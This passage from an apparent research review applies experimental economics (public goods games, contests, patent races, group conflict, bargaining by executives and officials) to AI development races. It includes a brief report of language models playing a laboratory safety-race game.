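China was not one of the 13 societies. Jin and colleagues also looked at earlier experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and ordinary public goods games, where a selfish player does best by giving nothing, and found no link between honour and cooperation in them. A concern for honour may therefore help people coordinate without making them more willing to sacrifice their own interests.

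### When the lowest contribution decides

Punishment can work even where antisocial punishment is common. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, tested this with 116 students in Valencia, because earlier experiments had found a lot of antisocial punishment in southern Europe. Groups of four received 50 units each per round and played one of two games:

- In the ordinary game, each player earned 50 − own contribution + 0.5 × everyone's contributions.
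- In the lowest-contribution game, each player earned 50 − own contribution + 2 × the smallest contribution in the group.

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 100 in either game. But suppose that three players contribute 50 and the fourth contributes 10:

| | Each of the three earns | The low contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 80 | 120 |
| Lowest-contribution game | 20 | 60 |

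The fourth player gains 20 units by contributing less than the others in the ordinary game, but loses 40 by doing so in the lowest-contribution game. The only selfish reason to contribute less in the second game is fear that someone else will. That game resembles a stag hunt, in which any contribution level is an equilibrium if all four players choose it.

Groups played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. The figures for earnings are the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that groups kept after paying for fines:

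| | Ordinary game | Lowest-contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Public good provided without punishment, as a share of the maximum | 41% | 53% |
| Public good provided with punishment | 60% | 83% |
| Earnings without punishment | 41% | 46% |
| Earnings with punishment | 18% | 69% |

Punishment left 11 of the 15 groups in the ordinary game poorer and 11 of the 14 groups in the lowest-contribution game richer. Students fined low contributors about as often in both games. But when they could fine someone who had contributed more than they had, they did so 33% of the time in the ordinary game and 8% of the time in the lowest-contribution game. High contributors cut back in the next round of the ordinary game, but in the lowest-contribution game they kept their contributions up and waited for the rest to catch up.

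Low contributors may have accepted fines more readily because they had nothing to gain by resisting the message. Fatas and Mateu didn't test this, and they worked in only one city. Every group played without punishment first, so practice or the fresh start halfway through may also have caused some of the improvement, though groups in the ordinary game had both too.

Some parts of AI safety depend on the least careful developer. If one company publishes a model that can help people make biological weapons, other companies' restrictions on similar models achieve much less. In Polborn's model of the race, catastrophe also depends on the least careful developer.

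Other parts are closer to the ordinary game. Research that makes every system easier to control adds up, no matter who does it. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 19%. If one of them reduces its own risk to 2%, the total falls to about 12%, even if the other changes nothing.

The more serious difference is that a race rewards the player who holds back on safety. Suppose everyone in the lowest-contribution game contributes 50 and one player drops to 49. That player saves 1 unit and loses 2. If the lowest contributor also won a prize worth more than 1, that player would come out ahead, and the others would then have a reason to drop to 48. Low contributors in an AI race would gain at other people's expense, as they do in the ordinary game, where the students in Valencia often fined generous contributors. So Fatas and Mateu's result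 gives some hope for punishment only if something else, such as liability or a shared prize, removes the advantage of being careless about safety.

### From national averages to governments

Herrmann and colleagues studied undergraduates from mostly middle-class families, and Romano and colleagues studied members of online survey panels. Andre and colleagues' samples represent whole populations much better. But even an accurate national average would poorly predict what a government will do, because the general public doesn't negotiate AI agreements.

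The amounts people give also overlap a great deal between countries. In an online pilot for Romano and colleagues' experiment, the amounts people gave had a standard deviation of about 34% of what they had. If choices in the United States and China vary this much and roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would give more than a randomly chosen Chinese person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two countries did not differ.

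Differences within a single city can be larger than that. In *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011) had residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne divide money with another person who had no say. People in the affluent neighbourhood gave away close to half on average, and people in the deprived one about a tenth. A country's leaders come from particular neighbourhoods, schools and parties, and they have usually beaten many rivals for their positions, so they could easily be much more or much less cooperative than the average citizen. The pressures of office may affect their behaviour more than their background or how they won power.

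A country's average level of cooperation doesn't reliably predict how its population behaves in a crisis. *Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Romano, Spadaro and colleagues, 2021) found no consistent link between a society's level of cooperation and how much its people protected others or supported public health rules. Andre and colleagues, by contrast, found higher vaccination rates in countries where people cooperated more in the study's game. Vaccination also depends on wealth and on how well a health service works, so this is weak evidence that cooperative attitudes raised vaccination rates.

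The link between antisocial punishment and the rule of law may be more relevant to governments than any ranking of countries. If people take revenge for fines partly because they don't trust courts and police to be fair, governments might take revenge too, since no court can reliably make a powerful state obey. Even if American and Chinese officials come from societies where people rarely punish the generous, they could still treat each other's sanctions as attacks to avenge.

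Officials could also do harm by taking the averages at face value. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a developer should keep up safety only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Suppose American officials read that Chinese participants gave away 36% of a hypothetical sum, and so became 40% rather than 60% confident that Beijing would keep up safety. They would start to race because of a figure that had nothing to do with the Chinese government.

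## What do people do when they are put in a race?

When experimenters give a prize to only one player, people often spend more on winning it than a purely selfish player would. In an experiment modelled on the AI race, people chose the unsafe option slightly more than half the time, though this doesn't show how selfish they were.

### A laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model by Han and colleagues into a game for two people. They recruited players online and asked each to act for a company developing a technology. The rules were:

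1. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps.
2. Two Safe players earn 1 point each in that round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
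4. The player who has taken more steps wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
5. The winner, or each tied player, may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% chance of a setback. Losers kept what they had earned in the rounds, however often they had played Unsafe. After each round, players saw both companies' moves, earnings, risk and progress.

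The main analysis covers 338 people. From the second round onward, they chose Unsafe this often:

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and people's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction.

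Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. A simple comparison suggests that this group played Unsafe significantly more than the other groups. But it played at a different time, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, and allowed for the influence paired players have on each other.

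### What a selfish player would do

Suppose each player picks one option and sticks to it for nine rounds. Two Safe players each earn 9 points from the rounds and half of the prize, for a total of 59. Two Unsafe players each earn 18 points and half of the prize, for a total of 68. But at a maximum risk of 60%, they keep those points only 40% of the time, so they average 27.2. An Unsafe player with a Safe rival takes the whole prize and leaves the rival with 5.4.

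| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe player with a Safe rival | Safe player with an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, playing Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players also do better than two Safe ones. So there is no dilemma, and even players who cared about each other would be better off if both played Unsafe. Yet people chose Safe in 36% of their moves. Some may have misjudged the odds or liked the word "safe", and others may have been far enough ahead to slow down.

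At 60% and 90% risk, this simplified game is a stag hunt. A player who had to choose once and for all should play Safe at 60% risk only if they were at least 68% sure that their rival would too. At 90% risk, a 3% chance that their rival would play Safe would be enough. If people had reasoned this way, they would have played Safe much more often at 90% risk than at 60%.

But players could change their minds between rounds, so Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these available, always playing Safe is never part of an equilibrium, because a rival can play Unsafe once, gain half a step and play Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that rival faces only a 10% chance of a setback and averages about 99 points instead of 59.

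When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players in equilibrium either always play Unsafe or start with Unsafe and then copy the other player. These strategies lead to the same moves when they meet. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy. Against someone who does that, starting with Unsafe and then copying earns about 62 points at a maximum risk of 60% but only about 47 at 90%, compared with 59 for starting with Safe. In equilibrium, then, nearly every move should be Unsafe at 60% and Safe at 90%.

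The players did neither, but they weren't facing rivals who followed equilibrium strategies. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds and the rival plays Unsafe in five of them, which is about average for the experiment. A player can then expect to earn:

| Player's Unsafe rounds | Result | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Ties | 60 | 43 | 32 |
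| 6 | Wins | 108 | 69 | 46 |
| 9 | Wins | 108 | 48 | 12 |

At both the 60% and 90% risks, the best number of Unsafe rounds is six, just enough to win. Players couldn't plan this exactly because they didn't know their rival's next move or when the race would end. But a selfish player trying to stay just ahead of an average rival might behave much the same at either risk, which could be why the two groups hardly differed. An Unsafe rate slightly above half therefore isn't evidence for or against selfishness.

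### What the players responded to

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In their fullest analysis, they estimate that if a player has just played Safe, is level with the rival and would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the rival raises that chance to about 65%.

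The effect is less certain in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others. In that analysis, the same player's chance rises only to 57%, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). But this analysis may understate the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han paired people at random, so if both members of a pair were reckless, one may have made the other reckless.

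Matching a rival's Unsafe move doesn't reveal a player's motive. A conditional cooperator might do so because it seems unfair to be the only careful one, while a selfish player might do so to avoid losing the prize, especially if the move suggests that the rival will play Unsafe again. The researchers asked people about their reasons and expectations only after the race, so they didn't measure how beliefs changed from round to round.

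The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, with a chance of about 57% where a level player would have a 50% chance. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again.

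The rules also reward this behaviour. A player who is too far behind to win earns 1.4 points more per round by playing Unsafe and faces no risk, because only winners suffer setbacks. A player in front can lower the risk of a setback by playing Safe. Selfish players would therefore tend to be more reckless when behind, even without any special fear of losing. The game differs in this respect from a real race, where a company in second place could still cause an accident.

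Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model like the one by Han and colleagues, and adjusted it to fit the human data. It fit best when earnings hardly affected whom the virtual players copied. A player copied someone who earned 10 points more with a probability of 52.5%, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect. If players picked among the four strategies at random, half of all moves would be Unsafe, which is close to what people did. So the model's good fit is weak evidence that people were following these strategies.

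The experiment has two other limits that matter for AI. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so we can't tell from the game whether people would take fewer risks to protect outsiders. Someone might gamble with £2 of their own but refuse to endanger a stranger. Every player also had a rival, so we can't tell whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone.

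### Spending too much to win

Economists have much more evidence from a simpler kind of race, which they call a contest. Players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, and they don't get the money back if they lose. In the most common version, a lottery contest, each player's chance of winning is

own spending / everyone's spending.

For *n* players who care only about their own average earnings, the Nash equilibrium is to spend

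prize × (*n* − 1) / *n*².

In the earliest such experiment, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, two players competed for $8. According to the formula, selfish players would spend $2 each, giving each an even chance of winning and an average gain of $2. If one player spends $3 while the other spends $2, the first wins 60% of the time but gains only $1.80 on average. A player who spends $1 against $2 wins a third of the time and gains $1.67. Selfish players therefore waste money in this contest, because they would have the same even chance of winning if they both spent almost nothing.

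Real players usually spend more than purely selfish players would. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and found significant overspending in 28. Median spending was 72% above the selfish equilibrium. If both players in the $8 contest overspent by that much, each would gain only 56 cents on average. Four players competing for a prize of 120 would lose money on average, because each would spend 38.7 for a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth 30.

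People overspend in some kinds of competition but not others. Sheremeta reports that average effort is close to what theory predicts in tournaments, where the best result wins and results depend on both effort and luck. In all-pay auctions, where the highest spender always wins, people overspend as they do in lottery contests. The original Armstrong model resembles an all-pay auction in that the highest score always wins. Luck matters more in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

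Theory often correctly predicts whether spending will rise or fall, even where it gets the amount wrong. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), a later review, reports that people spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck matters more. Total spending also rises with more competitors, though each may spend less. These results give some support to race models that predict more danger when the prize grows or luck matters less. But they concern spending to win a prize, and nobody in these contests could gain an advantage by endangering others.

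### Joy of winning, relative standing and error

Some people may simply enjoy winning. In an experiment that Sheremeta ran in 2010, groups of four competed 30 times for a prize of 120 and then once for a prize of 0. More than 40% of them spent money on the worthless prize, and those who spent more on it had also tended to spend more on the real ones. If a player values victory itself at *w*, the formula for equilibrium spending becomes

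(prize + *w*) × (*n* − 1) / *n*².

This pleasure would have to be worth 72% of the prize to explain overspending of 72% by itself. That seems like a lot, and the test may exaggerate how much people enjoy winning. Sheremeta notes that some people may have spent money to win nothing because they thought the experimenter expected it, or because they were confused in both tasks.

A love of winning would make the Armstrong race more dangerous. If a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0, its enmity is 0.4. An extra 30 points of pleasure from winning would raise that to 0.54. For five teams that don't know anyone's capability, with μ = 1, the risk of disaster would then rise from 50% to 63%. A model that counted only the profits from winning would leave out this added risk.

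Players may also care about how they compare with others. In the $8 contest, someone who wanted only to earn more than their rival would value keeping the $8 from the rival as much as winning it. Two such players would each spend $4 in equilibrium, twice what selfish players would spend, and gain nothing on average. Altruists would spend less. If both players valued a dollar for the other at 50 cents of their own, they would spend $1 each.

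Sheremeta describes work by Mago and colleagues, who estimated that 67% of their players behaved as if they wanted to earn more than the others. Other experiments found that spiteful people and people who dislike inequality compete harder. Fehr and Schmidt's fair-minded players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But in a contest someone has to end up behind, and people who hate being behind may spend more to avoid it. So people can depart from selfishness in ways that make a race worse.

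Players may also overspend by mistake, and the evidence for this explanation is good. Sheremeta gave some groups of four a budget of 60 per player and other groups 40, with a prize of 120 in both cases. In equilibrium, selfish players would spend 22.5 with either budget. Players who chose at random would average 30 with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller one. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0, so overspending disappeared when people had less to spend. Sheremeta acknowledges that the larger budget may also have made people feel richer and so spend more.

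Such mistakes could persist because their effect is hard to notice. If the other three players each spend 22.5, a player who spends 45 gains 3 on average, compared with 7.5 for also spending 22.5, the equilibrium amount. That difference of 4.5 is very hard to notice when the player either wins 120 or gets nothing in each round. People overspend less when experimenters divide the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a winner. Dividing the prize makes the results of their choices clearer, but it also removes the thrill of being the only winner.

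Overspending also grows with the number of competitors. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Error can explain this, because the equilibrium amount falls as players join while the range of possible mistakes stays the same. People may also overestimate small chances of winning, but that can't explain overspending between two players, because Sheremeta calculates that someone who distorts probabilities in the usual way would spend only about half the equilibrium amount against a single rival.

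In his later review, Sheremeta suggests that impulsivity may be one of the most important causes of overspending. He had measured it in an experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Almost 80% of the people in that experiment spent more than the equilibrium amount.

These causes probably work together, and nobody has cleanly measured how much each contributes. Their relative importance matters for AI because better advice might correct a mistake about the odds but wouldn't change a developer's desire to beat a particular rival. If error is the main cause, the contests are also weaker evidence about people's motives than the amount of overspending suggests.

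People can often avoid the waste if they have another way to settle the contest. Sheremeta cites experiments in which two contestants who could talk usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In others, players paid a rival not to compete or tossed a coin for the prize, and some kept to the result of the toss even though it wasn't binding. People also spent less when they had earned their budget than when the experimenter had given it to them.

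### Leaders and followers

Unlike contests decided by a single choice, a technology race gives competitors time to see who is ahead. Economists study this with patent races, where players invest over several rounds and try to reach a target first. In theory, the leader should invest more than the follower. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known model of this kind and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more towards the end, but this may have been because players generally invested more as the race went on.

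A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, produced results closer to the theory. Players invested most when they were level with their rival, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. Those who started behind were also less likely to win. Sheremeta reports that weaker players in other contests also usually cut back when they face a stronger rival, which economists call the discouragement effect.

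This looks like the opposite of what Fernández Domingos and Han found, but the two games reward speed differently. A follower in a patent race pays for every investment, even if the rival wins, and saves money by giving up. In the AI race game, going faster increases a follower's earnings in every round, and the risk costs them nothing unless they catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite tournament experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win. So falling behind may lead people to spend less but take more risks.

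An AI developer that falls behind may drop out if catching up requires another expensive data centre. If catching up only requires skipping a month of tests, it may take the risk, particularly if other people would bear most of the harm. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model of races between states, the dangerous laggard is one that still has a real chance of winning by cutting corners.

### Language models in the same race

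In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-person race under the same rules. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but its rival's last move had little influence on it, whereas people's next moves depended mostly on what their rival had just done. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the 10% risk and almost never at the 90% risk, while people played almost the same way at the two higher risks.

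The human players also differed from each other far more than GPT-5-nano's runs did. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A thousand runs of one model would therefore be more like a thousand races by a few similar people than a sample of the public.

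Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. They didn't report the same test for the seven models, so we can't assume that those models were weighing the risks.

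The models' play also largely followed the attitude to risk described in the prompt. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk instead of cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk, by contrast, had barely mattered.

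## Do groups, executives and officials behave like individual subjects?

The players in the laboratory AI race were individuals trying to win £2 for themselves. In the real race, boards, management teams and governments make the decisions, and their members answer to colleagues, shareholders or voters. Groups usually compete harder than individuals in a prisoner's dilemma. But the few chief executives and officials researchers have tested were no more selfish than students, and some were more generous.

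### Groups against groups

In a typical experiment, two groups play a prisoner's dilemma, and the members of each group discuss the game and agree on a choice. Psychologists compare these choices with those of two individuals playing the same game. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 such comparisons and found that groups generally competed more than individuals.

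Wildschut and colleagues trace the difference to fear and greed. In the safety game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is the wish to get 5 instead of 3 when the rival keeps up safety, and fear is the worry about getting 0 instead of 1 when the rival cuts it. Being in a group can strengthen both. Members who want the 5 can encourage each other, and people tend to expect more aggression from another group than from another person. Groups also give their members some anonymity, because the other side can't tell who argued for defecting.

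The difference between groups and individuals was larger when members made a joint decision, when the conflict of interest was severe and when the two sides could talk freely. The last result counts against relying on pledges between companies, because it probably means that talking reassures two groups less than it reassures two individuals. The difference was smaller when the opponent reliably copied the other side's last move. A group facing such an opponent gains less from defecting, since the opponent will defect in return, and has less reason to fear being exploited if it cooperates, since the opponent will then cooperate too.

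Later work mostly supports the basic finding. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) notes that researchers have also found it in Japan, outside the laboratory, and in negotiations where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (2025) still calls it robust.

The 2015 paper also found that making people answer for their choices widened the gap between groups and individuals, because it made members follow a norm of favouring their own side. This is hard to explain if groups compete because their members can hide, since accountability should then narrow the gap. An official who negotiates in full view of colleagues at home may therefore be tougher than one who negotiates in private.

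Economists tend to explain the difference another way. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude that groups come closer than individuals to the choices game theory predicts, and that individuals are more influenced by biases, limited reasoning and concern for others. So part of the difference may be that groups understand the game better. If a member contributes by mistake, the others are likely to point it out.

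If so, groups should cooperate more than individuals when cooperating earns them more, and sometimes they do. Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two play prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds. The teams cooperated less than individuals at first, as the psychologists would expect, but soon cooperated more. Their discussions showed that they had noticed how much both sides would earn by cooperating until near the end. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) found that teams were better than individuals at reaching the best outcome in coordination games, where nobody gains by exploiting the others.

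So the effect of replacing individuals with organisations depends heavily on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it probably makes cooperation less likely. In a stag hunt, it could make cooperation more likely, provided the organisations aren't also more afraid of each other than individuals would be.

### Loyalty that feeds a conflict

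Cooperation inside a group can harm people outside it. The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied this with team games. In one version, two teams of three play each other, and each token a player keeps is worth 2 to that player. A token given to the team adds 1 to the payoff of each member, including the giver, and takes 1 from each rival.

Giving a token costs the giver 1, after counting the giver's own share of the benefit, but leaves the team as a whole 1 better off. The six players together lose 2. If everybody gives everything, the gains and losses between the teams cancel out, and each player ends up 2 poorer for every token they gave. A selfish player would therefore keep the tokens, and if all the players were selfish, neither team would harm the other.

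Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994) compared a game between two teams with a dilemma inside a single group, where giving cost each player the same amount. People gave about twice as often when there was a rival team. Their giving resembled the generosity seen in earlier experiments, but here it was wasteful.

The players may not have wanted to hurt their rivals. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) added a second fund, which helped the team just as much without taking anything from the other side. Players gave almost exclusively to this harmless fund. When team members could talk among themselves, they gave more to it, but no more to the harmful one. Similarly, Romano and colleagues found that people favour compatriots without trying to harm foreigners. In an AI race, though, helping one's own side win usually hurts the rival's chances, so loyal people may have no way to help their side without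 harming the other.

A similar problem arises in contests for a prize. In an experiment by Abbink, Brandts, Herrmann and Orzen (2010), two groups of four bought lottery tickets, and every member of the winning group received 1,000 points. A group's chance of winning was its share of all the tickets. Suppose that each member cares only about their own earnings. A member who spends a point gets a quarter of what it earns for the group, so the four free ride on each other, and in equilibrium the whole group spends 250 points. That is as much as one person would spend against one rival. If the members cared equally about all four, the group would spend four times as much:

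| | Each group spends | Each member spends | Each member's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members look after themselves | 250 | 62.5 | 437.5 |
| Members act for the whole group | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

Either way, each group wins half the time. Free riding is good for everybody here because it keeps the fight small.

In an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, individuals competing one against one overspent, as in other contests, and groups spent substantially more than individuals. The researchers then let members of a group fine each other after seeing what each had spent. In theory this should have changed nothing, but groups spent even more. Fines also raise contributions in many public goods games, but here the contributions went toward competing with another group.

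In a later experiment, Abbink and colleagues (2012) used a prisoner's dilemma to measure how pro-social people were, then put them into a group conflict. They concluded that the conflict came from parochial altruism, a willingness to sacrifice for one's own group that extends to harming another group.

So the mechanisms that make people cooperate within a group can intensify competition between groups. A company whose employees trust each other, believe in its mission and frown on slackers will probably develop AI faster. A government that persuades its companies to pool their chips and researchers against a foreign rival may get them to cooperate but make cooperation with the rival harder. Sharing the prize between the rivals would avoid this by leaving them less to fight over.

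### Executives and officials in the laboratory

*The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) compared 132 students with 102 Americans who had an average of 21 years' experience. Sixty-seven of the experienced group, including former members of Congress, had held senior posts in government. Another 27 were senior strategists at companies, and eight came from think tanks and similar organisations.

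Everyone played the ultimatum game. One player proposed how to split a $100 lottery prize, and the other stated the smallest share they would accept. If the offer was below that share, neither got anything. A purely selfish responder would accept a dollar.

| | Elites | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $43 | $39 |
| Average minimum demand | $31 | $25 |

Elites therefore gave up more money than students to avoid an unequal split. If demands followed a bell curve, about half of the elites and 38% of the students would reject an offer of $30.

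The higher offers are much weaker evidence of generosity. On the same assumption, a purely selfish proposer who knew the demands would offer about $47 to elites and $42 to students, slightly more than the two groups actually offered. In UC Merced's *Study: Real-World Negotiators Bargain More Fairly*, LeVeck suggested that negotiators learn over their careers that making fair offers and refusing low ones is good for them. UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* says instead that policymakers care more about fairness than other people do. LeVeck and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, noting that people may reject low offers out of spite and that some research has found no link between rejecting low offers and being generous in other games.

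They also tried to explain why elites demanded more. Elites were more patient and better at anticipating other people's moves, but people with these traits made lower demands. By the paper's estimates, either trait should have lowered the elites' average demand by about $2, yet elites demanded $6 more on average. Experience is a more promising explanation, because the most experienced elites demanded the most. These elites were also the oldest, but age made no such difference in a sample of 1,007 people recruited online. LeVeck and colleagues can't tell whether experience makes people tougher or whether tough people have longer careers.

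Officials who refuse unfair deals may be harder to exploit when negotiating an AI treaty. But they may also reject a treaty that would make both countries safer, because it would leave the other country further ahead.

Serving politicians also made generous offers, though with imaginary money. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, asked 1,109 of them in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States to play the same game with 1,000 dollars, euros or francs. They offered 54% on average, compared with 40% to 43% in studies of ordinary people, and would accept 26%. The researchers used imaginary money because paying politicians would have been ethically questionable and perhaps illegal. Some politicians may also have wanted to look fair, and fewer than 4% of those invited in the United States took part.

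The most useful result for AI is how much the other player's party mattered:

| Other player | Average offer | Average minimum demand |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen who supports the same party | 64% | 17% |
| Citizen who supports a rival party | 53% | 28% |
| Politician from the same party | 51% | 29% |
| Politician from a rival party | 45% | 34% |

Politicians favoured their own side in every country, but less when dealing with colleagues than with voters. Sheffer and colleagues think legislatures may teach their members to work with opponents. If they are right, regular dealings between American and Chinese officials might do the same, though none of the politicians in the study bargained with a foreigner. Legislators also share an institution and need each other's votes on the next bill, which is less true of rival governments.

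### Trust among chief executives

In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) tested 126 students and 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, with most of the executives tested at their industry's annual conference. Participants played a version of the game that Kovacs and colleagues used, in anonymous pairs. Each player started with 10 units. The experimenters tripled whatever the first player sent, and the second player decided how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player who expected this would send nothing.

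In another version, the first player could attach a threat that the second player would lose 4 units for returning less than the first had asked for. The first player got none of the fine. A unit was worth $2 to the executives and 20 cents to the students, to make the stakes comparable despite their very different incomes.

| | Executives | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Units sent, no fine available | 5.9 | 4.0 |
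| Share of the tripled money returned, no fine available | 44% | 32% |
| First players who threatened a fine when they could | 61% | 79% |
| Share returned after a threat | 33% | 35% |
| Share returned when the first player could have made a threat but didn't | 61% | 53% |

Executives trusted each other more and repaid that trust more. Without fines, first players ended with 11.8 units on average, compared with the 10 they could have kept by sending nothing, so sending money might have been a selfish bet on the other player's honesty. Executives who returned money had no selfish reason to do so, because the game was over.

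Threats backfired. Second players returned the most to first players who could have threatened them and chose not to, even after Fehr and List accounted for the larger sums those first players had sent. Most first players still made the threat, although executives who did so ended with 10.0 units and those who didn't ended with 16.5. First players who made the threat may have overestimated how much other people respond to money, or may have wanted to see a cheat punished.

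However, the fine was only 4 units. Executives who used it sent 6.5 units on average and asked for about 13 back, so a selfish partner would rather take the fine than return that much. The result is a reason to avoid token penalties, which offend people without deterring them, but it is weak evidence about penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. It also comes from only 38 pairs of executives.

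The experiment also can't show that running a company makes people trustworthy. The executives were older, richer and more often male than the students, and Fehr and List didn't compare them with a matching group of people in other jobs. The executives were also playing for themselves. Someone who returns $30 of their own might feel obliged to keep $30 million of shareholders' money.

### How different are elites from the public?

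Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from ordinary people, so it helps to know how often elites respond differently. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer brought together experiments run on both groups. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that only 19 of the 162 comparisons (11.7%) showed a statistically significant difference, and that this result held in many of the replication's checks.

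These comparisons measure how people react to a change, not how cooperative they were to begin with. Suppose that news of a broken promise cuts support for a treaty from 60% to 40% among the public and from 80% to 60% among officials. Support falls by 20 points in both groups, even though officials favour the treaty much more. Kertzer's result is therefore some reason to think that elites will respond to a rival's behaviour in the same direction as volunteers, but it is a poor guide to how much elites will cooperate overall. A difference that isn't statistically significant may also be real, particularly when few members of the elite took part.

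Kertzer also found that elites and the public have similar views on foreign policy after accounting for demographic differences. In his abstract, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many gaps in attitudes to the kinds of people who make up the elite rather than to their expertise.

Other studies have similar findings. *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, found that patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many member countries, and the pattern was similar among students and American policy elites. *Fair is Fair* (2015) combined a bargaining experiment with archives of British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. It found that negotiators who cared about others were less inclined to exploit a strong position, but acted like selfish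 ones when the other side was consistently selfish, which is very close to conditional cooperation.

Officials can also resemble the public in less reassuring ways. Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments in which local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party in power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in highly competitive districts.

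### Can an organisation afford a conscience?

Even if executives and officials are as decent as anyone else, their organisations may not let them act that way. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets select firms that make profits, whatever their managers intended. Han and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where developers copy whoever earns more. If careful AI companies lose customers and investors to careless ones, the industry will become careless even if nobody becomes more selfish.

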